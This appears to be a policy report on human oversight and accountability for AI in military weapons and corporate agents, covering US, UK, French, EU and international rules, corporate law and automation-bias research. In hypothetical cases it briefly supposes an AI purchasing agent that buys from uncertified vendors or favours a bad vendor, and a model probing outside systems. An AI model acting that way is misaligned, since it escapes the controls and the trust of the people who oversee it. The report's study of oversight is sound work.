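President Trump signed the national security memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Its best-known phrase on oversight makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command" for "these obligations". The phrase refers to the memorandum's preceding obligations on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, which do not cover the choice of whom to strike. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim more broadly, as preserving clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command.

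Another part of the memorandum covers every AI system that national security agencies adopt, including weapons. The White House requires these systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can do this, so the definition doesn't require anyone to approve an action beforehand.

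The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command instead of with an outside regulator. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. A commander who neglects these duties therefore answers mainly to a superior, and this works well except when the superior wanted the duties neglected.

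NSPM-11 also required the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a rapid rewrite sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the directive's 2023 version, is less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he would also like Congress to write the central role of humans into law.

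In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. Officials may have finished a revision without announcing it, as they did with another set of rules earlier in the year.

### Systems that start actions

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. The public learned of it only in June, through a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. A new chapter describes current practice as having a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions". It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop, and from decision-support systems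 to systems in charge.

At one point the chapter predicts that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without providing any. It also keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use.

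When asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't quite contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the reply doesn't specify which decisions are "critical". It is also hard to reconcile with a Patriot battery in automatic mode, unless the official didn't count the Patriot's older software as AI.

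Another official went further and told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not guarantee this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without a person's approval. The Pentagon could make the official's statement true by requiring such approval in the update, but it would then have to give up or exempt the automatic modes that missile defence depends on.

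The doctrine is better evidence of what military planners expect than of what armed units do today, since it does not order anyone to hand decisions to AI. It still affects commanders, because officers learn targeting from it. A staff that expects systems to start actions will buy equipment and train operators for monitoring, and may later have too few people who can still do the work that used to come before approval.

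### The draft defence act for 2027

The Pentagon can change its own directives, but Congress can write rules into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. LawAI notes that last year's act required a steering committee of senior officials to prepare policy on advanced AI. This year's drafts deal directly with autonomous weapons, partly in response to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models.

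The version of the rules that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific controls (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", without a definition | The same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
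| Supervision | A feature of some autonomous weapons only | Systems must allow operators to supervise them |
| Stopping the system | Clear procedures for switching functions off | A way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that allows manual control |
| Records | Technologies and data sources that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures | Monitoring of individual systems | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
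| Nuclear launch | No specific rule | A ban on using AI for the decision |

The requirement for supervision might change military practice the most. By Liang's account, a weapon that nobody can stop after launch would not comply. The Israeli Harpy is such a weapon. It's less clear whether a drone would comply if people can supervise it only until an enemy jams its radio, which is largely the situation armies want autonomy for. If the law counts a drone as supervised because it can receive orders when nobody is jamming it, the rule changes little. If the link has to work during the attack, the rule excludes many of the weapons the Pentagon most wants, and the same committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

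The records would help investigators and senior officers who review an attack afterwards. A repository of near misses would let commanders learn that the model they use had almost fired on an airliner in another region. Aviation authorities have collected reports of near misses for decades for this reason. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons perform as expected, but the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

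The House of Representatives' bill would require the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the detail to the department. A draft outline by the House Armed Services Committee also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, so the two chambers agree more on reporting incidents than on controlling weapons.

Much of the Senate language comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Republicans on the committee accepted the language, but it has not become law. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. In the full Senate, a procedural vote to open debate failed on 14 July, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the Senate had not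 returned to the bill by mid-November.

By then, staff of the two armed services committees were working on a compromise. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the committees' leaders were still negotiating after Thanksgiving. The bills expire if Congress doesn't pass a final act before 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the controls could return even if this version fails.

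### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Rules also depend on which officers must apply them. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The United States has 11 combatant commands, and the newest is Space Command, created in 2019 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A small team called Project Agincourt is preparing the new command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team wants to propose a commander to the president by 7 January and reach a first working stage by 1 October 2027.

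Under US law, orders for military operations normally run from the president to the secretary of defense and then to a combatant commander. The armed services, such as the army and navy, recruit, train and equip the forces. The new command would combine parts of both roles. It would rank below the secretary, alongside the regional commands, but Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" to buy and supply drones and robots for all the forces.

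The regional commanders would probably still give the orders to use these systems in combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which the project's leaders say that each theatre should build its own mix of systems. The Senate's draft act contains a similar command, which Liang reports would use its systems in operations "through other combatant commands". In the invented battery's chain of command, the new four-star officer would therefore help choose the system, train for it and write the doctrine, while the theatre commander would decide what it may shoot at and when.

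That arrangement could help oversight, because one headquarters would know how the same software had behaved in Europe and in the Pacific, and would have a reason to fix it for everybody. But the command's purpose is to get autonomous systems into use quickly. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the Senate's version would also have authority over operational testing. An officer whose success depends on fielding drones would then have considerable influence over whether they are declared ready, which is a good reason to keep the separate testing office strong.

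Sources differ on whether Congress must approve a new combatant command. Vincent writes that a statute must authorise it. According to National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, as happened with Space Command. The Senate must still confirm the commander, and the special buying powers may need legislation. The second account is more convincing because it identifies the legal provision and a recent precedent. According to the project's own memo, the secretary could also delegate powers he already has if Congress does nothing. This may matter soon, since Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the command in the defence act as weak.

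### British and French rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its policy in June 2022 in a paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the system's operating limits beforehand. Like the American directive, the British policy doesn't require a human in the loop for every shot.

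Britain goes further by naming the people responsible. One of its five ethical principles requires its defence ministry to establish clearly who is responsible for a system and how people will control it, from design to retirement. Under detailed rules from November 2024, each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, so an investigator who wanted to know why a British unit deployed a particular system would know which office to ask first.

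France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2019 its armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. Two years later, the ministry's ethics committee specified that it would forbid any weapon that can both change its own operating rules beyond the framework people set and act without the human command assessing the situation. It would allow a weapon with some autonomous functions if the command sets the framework and only the command can change it.

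France and the United States may permit much the same equipment, even though the French position looks stricter, because they define autonomous weapons differently. A Patriot missile battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but it would count as only partly autonomous in France because it can't rewrite its own rules. The French test is more relevant to systems based on language models, because an AI agent that breaks a general order into its own goals comes closer to changing its instructions than any missile battery does.

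### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from 1980 that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which requires states to operate these systems "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

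That phrase makes the whole chain of command accountable, not just the soldier at the end of it. Another principle states that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Neither principle specifies what a minister, a commander or an operator has to do. A state could run a battery in automatic mode all year and claim to satisfy both if it could name the officers in charge.

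By 2025 the group's chair had circulated a much more detailed draft built around "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an attack. The similarity of these limits to those in Directive 3000.09 suggests that governments could agree on a good deal of substance even while they argue about its legal form. In September 2025 a group of 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft.

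The expert group agreed on a text in 2026, and the November conference in Geneva provided a two-year mandate. An agreement among experts doesn't bind an army as a treaty does, so the dispute over a treaty is still unresolved.

More than 120 states favour a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with Austria, Brazil and Mexico among the most active. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants a ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for further consultations, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

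The United States, Russia, India and Israel have long resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons. They mainly argue that the law of war already applies to every weapon, and that commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever equipment they use. The United States has also argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise. China says it supports a ban, but in a 2022 paper it defined the banned weapons so narrowly that an army could accept the ban and give up almost nothing. The definition requires a combination of traits, including being impossible to stop and evolving beyond human expectations.

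The law of war prohibits certain results, such as attacks on civilians, but it doesn't settle how much a person must know before letting a machine choose a target. This gives supporters of a treaty a good reply to opponents who argue from existing law. The opponents' objection about verification is stronger, because an inspector who looks at a Patriot launcher can't tell which mode the crew will use in a war. A treaty could require records that investigators can read after an attack, as the Senate's draft does, but states would have to let outsiders see them.

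The talks also work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. States that want a treaty could leave the Geneva talks and negotiate without the others, as some did over landmines in the 1990s. The resulting treaty would be stronger, but the countries whose armies own most of the weapons probably wouldn't join it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons, because no army wants a computer to start a war by mistake. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by the United States and China. The statement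 is a political commitment with no means of verification. Russia has made no comparable joint promise with either country.

The difference between the two formulas matters for the chain of command. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors. He had no authority to launch anything. His job was to *inform* the decision, a step the three Western governments promised to keep under human control. A promise that covers only the decision would let a state replace an officer in his role with software and leave its president to decide a few minutes later based on the software's warning.

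American rules are moving towards the narrower formula. In 2024 the Biden administration forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum that this rule accompanied, together with its "associated guidance", so the prohibition has apparently lapsed, although a classified annex ordered by the White House could contain a replacement. A law of December 2024 still declares as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This wording protects human control over the execution of an order better than human control over the warning that leads to it.

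The Senate's draft for 2027 would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president would still have to give the order, but an AI system could draw up the list of targets he chooses from.

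## What do the rules require of people who run companies?

Directors, executives and supervisors take their duties from separate laws, most of which judges and lawmakers wrote without AI in mind. Companies have no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon rule that names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon. The laws that apply depend on where the company operates and what its AI system does. For example, an AI agent that picks vendors would fall under several more rules if it also decided which employees to dismiss.

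### What directors have to watch

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely determine what a US board must do. The duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about 250 million dollars for illegally rewarding doctors who referred patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must at least try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need.

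In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera (2026) describes two ways directors can breach this duty. They can fail to set up any reasonable reporting system, or they can have one and consciously fail to monitor it or respond to its warnings. In both cases, shareholders must prove that the directors acted in bad faith, so a director who reads the reports carefully but draws the wrong conclusion has not breached the duty.

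Courts look harder at risks central to the business, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The leading example is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 ruling about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died in 2015 after the company's products spread listeria. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes showed no sign that anyone had told it about the reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case against the directors go ahead, reasoning that a company that sells only ice cream can't leave food safety entirely to its managers.

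Suppose the manufacturer in the invented case makes brakes, and its agent buys the material for the pads. Ensuring that vendors hold valid safety certificates is then as central to the company as controlling listeria was to Blue Bell. The directors would need regular reports on what the agent buys and a person whose job is to bring them bad news. If internal audit found that the agent had twice bought from uncertified vendors, they would have to respond. Separate checks by individual departments might not be enough. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, an analysis by the law firm Akin, argues that boards must look at AI risk across the whole company.

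The duty is weaker for mistakes that only cost money. In 2009 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored the danger of subprime mortgages, because judging business risk is the directors' job. If the agent overpays for steel all year, shareholders will probably have no oversight claim. They will have a stronger case if the agent buys from a country under sanctions and the board ignores warnings.

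Two cases about Boeing show how much a reporting system protects a board. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued over the board's oversight of safety. The court let the case proceed, and it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Wachtell Lipton (2026) describes Boeing's reforms, which included a board committee for aerospace safety. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft above Portland, Oregon, and shareholders sued again, alleging that the company's leaders had ignored dozens of warnings. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) explains that the court dismissed the claim on 13 August 2026, finding that the board had robust reporting mechanisms and had exercised business judgment.

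So a board can satisfy the law and still preside over a dangerous failure. Allen called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the court did allow one, about sexual misconduct, to proceed against a company's directors and chief executive. But according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the 8-billion-dollar claim against Meta's directors and officers was perhaps the first involving a public company's director to reach trial. That trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled the next day.

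No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Bongiorno and colleagues note that people often can't tell why a model behaved as it did, which complicates both monitoring and any later inquiry. This matters for a test based on bad faith, because directors can't ignore a warning that never reaches them. A colleague may complain when a human buyer favours a bad vendor, but if an AI agent does the same, there may be no sign of it until a brake fails. If courts looked only at ignored warnings, a board would be safer from liability the less its company monitored. Courts can avoid this by asking whether the board made a real effort to have anyone monitor the agent.

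### What officers owe

The Court of Chancery ruled in January 2023 that officers owe a duty of oversight much like that of directors. Until then it was unclear whether the duty also bound executives below the board. The case concerned David Fairhurst, head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until the company dismissed him for cause in 2019. McCarter & English note that his job was to provide a safe and respectful workplace. Shareholders accused him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment.

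An officer's duty mostly covers the officer's own area, which for the chief executive is the whole company. The head of purchasing would have to make a good-faith effort to know what the agent does, and would have to deal with warning signs or report them upward. Part of the reasoning in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) is that a board meets only a few times a year and depends on day-to-day managers for timely information.

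Officers, like directors, are liable only if they acted in bad faith. JD Supra reports that the same judge dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors five weeks after the ruling on Fairhurst, because the shareholders had not alleged enough to suggest bad faith. The ruling on officers still matters when the directors never heard about a problem. They may then be innocent, but a head of purchasing who kept quiet about the agent skipping certificates has breached a duty of her own.

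### One named person for each function

British financial regulators make firms write down in advance which officer is responsible for what, while Delaware's courts work this out after a disaster. After the banking crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019.

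Anyone taking a designated senior role first needs a regulator's approval. The firm writes a statement of that person's responsibilities, and larger firms also keep a map of how all the statements fit together, so that every activity has a named person responsible for it. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can fine or ban them. To do so, it must show that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position, which is much easier to prove than bad faith.

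A failure at the British bank TSB resembles what might happen with an AI supplier. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, which a sister company called SABIS had prepared and would run. Many customers then could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, 81,620 pounds. He was still responsible even though TSB had hired SABIS to run the platform, and he had relied on assurances that SABIS was ready without testing them enough.

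The regime has no specific role for AI. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator, took the view that existing roles cover it, mainly those of the executives in charge of operations and risk. A purchasing agent that also books freight and directs other agents would test that approach, because its work would fall under several executives. Someone would have to decide whose statement of responsibilities includes an agent that another agent set to work.

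Regulators have fined few senior managers under the model, and in July 2025 the Treasury proposed to lighten it, partly by letting regulators approve fewer roles in advance. It also covers only finance, so the invented manufacturer could copy it but doesn't have to. Still, investigators can use it to find out whose job this was, which is usually their first question, and the paperwork for one AI system might take a page.

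The nearest American rule, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, is narrower. Passed after the collapse of WorldCom and Enron, it requires the chief executive and finance chief of every public company to personally certify its accounts and their own evaluation of its controls over disclosure. Wilfully signing a false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. If the purchasing agent's orders flow into the accounts, these two executives have to know that the figures are reliable, but they don't have to certify that the brake pads are reliable.

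### What a supervisor must be able to do

European Union law has the most detailed rules for the person overseeing an AI system. The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in machinery.

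Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

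The stop has to leave the system in a safe state. If the supervisor halts the purchasing agent between two steps, the agent may have cancelled the old vendor's contract but not yet signed the new one, which could close the factory. The designers would have to decide which steps the agent must finish or undo before stopping.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The most useful of these requirements is authority, which supervisors don't really have if they can press stop but expect a reprimand for every hour of lost production.

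For most systems, the Act does not specify whether a human must be in the loop or on the loop. One exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

Companies don't yet have to follow any of these high-risk rules. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that summer. They will now apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products such as lifts from 2 August 2028. After that, a company that neglects its duties as a deployer can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. The company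 is responsible for paying the fine, not the supervisor.

Neither of the two invented systems would have to comply even then. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover the air-defence battery. The purchasing agent would not have to comply because buying parts is not on the list of high-risk uses. Managing workers is on the list, so the agent would come under the rules if the manufacturer let it score its human buyers or assign them tasks according to their behaviour. The Act sorts systems mainly by the danger to people's health, safety and rights, and even a very expensive order for steel does not directly threaten any of these.

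### Decisions about people

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly agrees. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

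The word "solely" matters because a company could have a clerk approve every automated decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated.

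The same year, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, which gives loan applicants legal protection even when a person nominally makes the decision. By contrast, under Directive 3000.09, the American rule on autonomous weapons, software that recommends a target doesn't need the review because a person formally makes the choice.

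The article protects people, not companies, so most of the manufacturer's vendors can't invoke it. A self-employed toolmaker might be able to if the agent drops her from its list and she depends on the manufacturer's orders.

California has a similar rule for the workplace. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision, using evidence such as personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's own work. If the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or finds the system's output misleading, the employer may not use the output.

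The employer must then tell the employee in writing that software was the main basis for the decision, that a human confirmed it, and whom to contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. This process involves a human before the dismissal takes effect, whereas Article 22 often lets a company decide first and involve a human on request.

The rule has several weak points. It doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes. It lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that the system used, so if a faulty sensor recorded a warehouse worker as idle, the reviewer could check the sensor's record and agree. The penalty of $500 per violation is small for a large employer, although a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages. A worker can't sue under the act alone. The successive drafts in CalMatters'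 *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed provisions that would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of 12 months of their own data.

Once someone shows that a system was used, the act requires the employer to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. This gives companies a reason to record what the reviewer looked at. However, the clause mistakenly refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the act refers to termination, so an employer may argue that dismissals are not covered.

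Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and required notice before a company used such a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. HR Dive reported that he objected to burdening businesses that use "even the most innocuous tools". The 2026 act exempts systems that an employer needs to fulfil a federal defence contract, so a firm that makes launchers might be exempt for that part of its work.

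### The White House accord

Most of these duties apply to companies that use AI systems, though the EU's AI Act also binds those that develop or sell them. On 29 September 2026, six companies that supply AI models or chips made promises about their own oversight by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

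The accord has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and has faults corrected.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
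- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The design applies the idea of oversight at every level and is close to the reporting system that Delaware's courts look for. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and also described it as self-policing (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

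On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December its members met the six companies and set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

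Oddly, the auditors will start a month before the standards they should check against are due. The government won't appoint the auditors, and the accord doesn't prescribe a testing method. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but since 2002 a public board has inspected those auditors, and it can bar them from the work. The accord gives nobody such powers over the auditors of AI models.

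The accord could still have some legal effect through other laws. Suppose an auditor reports to a board committee that a model has been probing outside systems, and the committee does nothing. If the company is a signatory incorporated in Delaware, shareholders could use that report to support a claim that the directors failed in their duty of oversight. Before the accord, the directors might never have received it. No court has tested this, and a cautious board might respond by asking its auditor to put less in writing.

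None of this applies to the manufacturer. Its supplier may have an auditor and a board committee for the model, but neither will check the spending limit or the list of approved vendors.

### The army and the company compared

The two invented cases can now stand side by side. The entries assume American rules for the battery's army and for the manufacturer.

| | Air-defence battery | Purchasing system |
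|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | The minister approves the purchase; the theatre commander sets the targets; the battery commander picks the mode | The chief executive hands over the function under the board's eye; the head of purchasing sets the spending limit |
| Who can stop it? | The soldier, within seconds; his commanders; the supplier, by cutting off the model | The supervisor, usually within hours; her superiors; the supplier, by cutting off the model |
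| What do the records show? | Technologies and data sources that staff can audit; the logic behind each target only if Congress adopts the Senate's draft | Orders and payments; the agent's reasons only if the company chooses to log them |
| Who learns of a failure? | Superiors and military investigators; the public if the army or the press reveals it | The head of purchasing and perhaps the audit committee; investors if the loss is large enough |
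| What sanction can follow? | Loss of command, a court martial or a war-crimes trial | Loss of a job or bonus, a fine on the company, or a shareholders' suit if there was bad faith |

The military and corporate rules are most alike in the first two rows and differ most clearly in punishment. Under the international law of command responsibility, a military commander can go to prison for subordinates' war crimes that she should have known about and failed to prevent. A Delaware director is liable for poor oversight only if she acted in bad faith, and then she owes money, which insurance often covers. The commander can therefore be held liable for a lesser fault and faces a heavier penalty.

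Company law also limits shareholders' losses to what they paid for their shares, so if the brakes kill more people than the manufacturer can compensate, the remaining victims may get nothing. Lawmakers accept this because few people would invest in a business if they risked losing their house. As a result, the people who gain most from replacing supervisors with software don't bear all the losses when it fails.

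The rules for companies have exceptions. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a food warehouse. Park had left the cleaning to subordinates, but he had the authority to fix the problem, and under food and drug law that was enough to convict him. This comes close to command responsibility, although he was fined only 250 dollars.

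Outsiders can also find out more about companies than about armies. An army has good reasons to hide how its battery chooses targets, since an enemy who knew could fly around it. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine was in force for about two months before the public heard of it. A listed company must tell investors about serious risks and losses, and investors who suspect wrongdoing can ask a Delaware court to let them read board papers. The shareholder who sued over Blue Bell did not need an insider, because he could rely on what was missing from the board minutes he obtained.

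Companies keep secrets as well. A privately held manufacturer publishes little, and since 2025 Delaware law has mostly limited the records shareholders can inspect to formal papers such as minutes. Customers whose brakes failed have no right to see those papers, though they could demand documents once they sued. The family of an aircrew that the battery shot down could request the battery commander's orders under a freedom-of-information law, but the army could refuse because the orders are classified.

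## Do human overseers catch what a system gets wrong?

Rules that put a person in charge of a system assume the person will notice its mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption since the 1990s, mostly with volunteers at computer screens. People catch some mistakes but miss many, especially when the system is usually right or when they have nothing to check it against.

### Experiments on automation bias

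In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored instruments on a simulated flight. The instruments were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention, and it was usually right. The students who had only the instruments did better than those who also had the aid.

Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, which psychologists call errors of omission. They also made errors of commission, following wrong instructions from the aid even though their instruments showed otherwise. The soldier in the invented air-defence battery could make either error. He might overlook a bomber because the system failed to mark it, or let the system fire on an airliner although he has its flight plan on his desk.

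*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right half the time, at random.

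People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. The recommendation contradicted them about half the time by chance, so they may have given way in nearly half of the disagreements. Background in AI made a modest difference. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background changed their answer about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about a technology become overconfident about it, and that they learn its limits as they learn more.

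Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. It doesn't lower your expected accuracy if you were guessing, and many participants nearly were. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. According to the paper's tables, the cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds and the civilians in 23%. The paper's text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, without explaining why these figures differ from the tables. By either count, the cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the civilians.

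Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education makes officers better at judging when to trust AI. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. People who know the answer have less reason to change it. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

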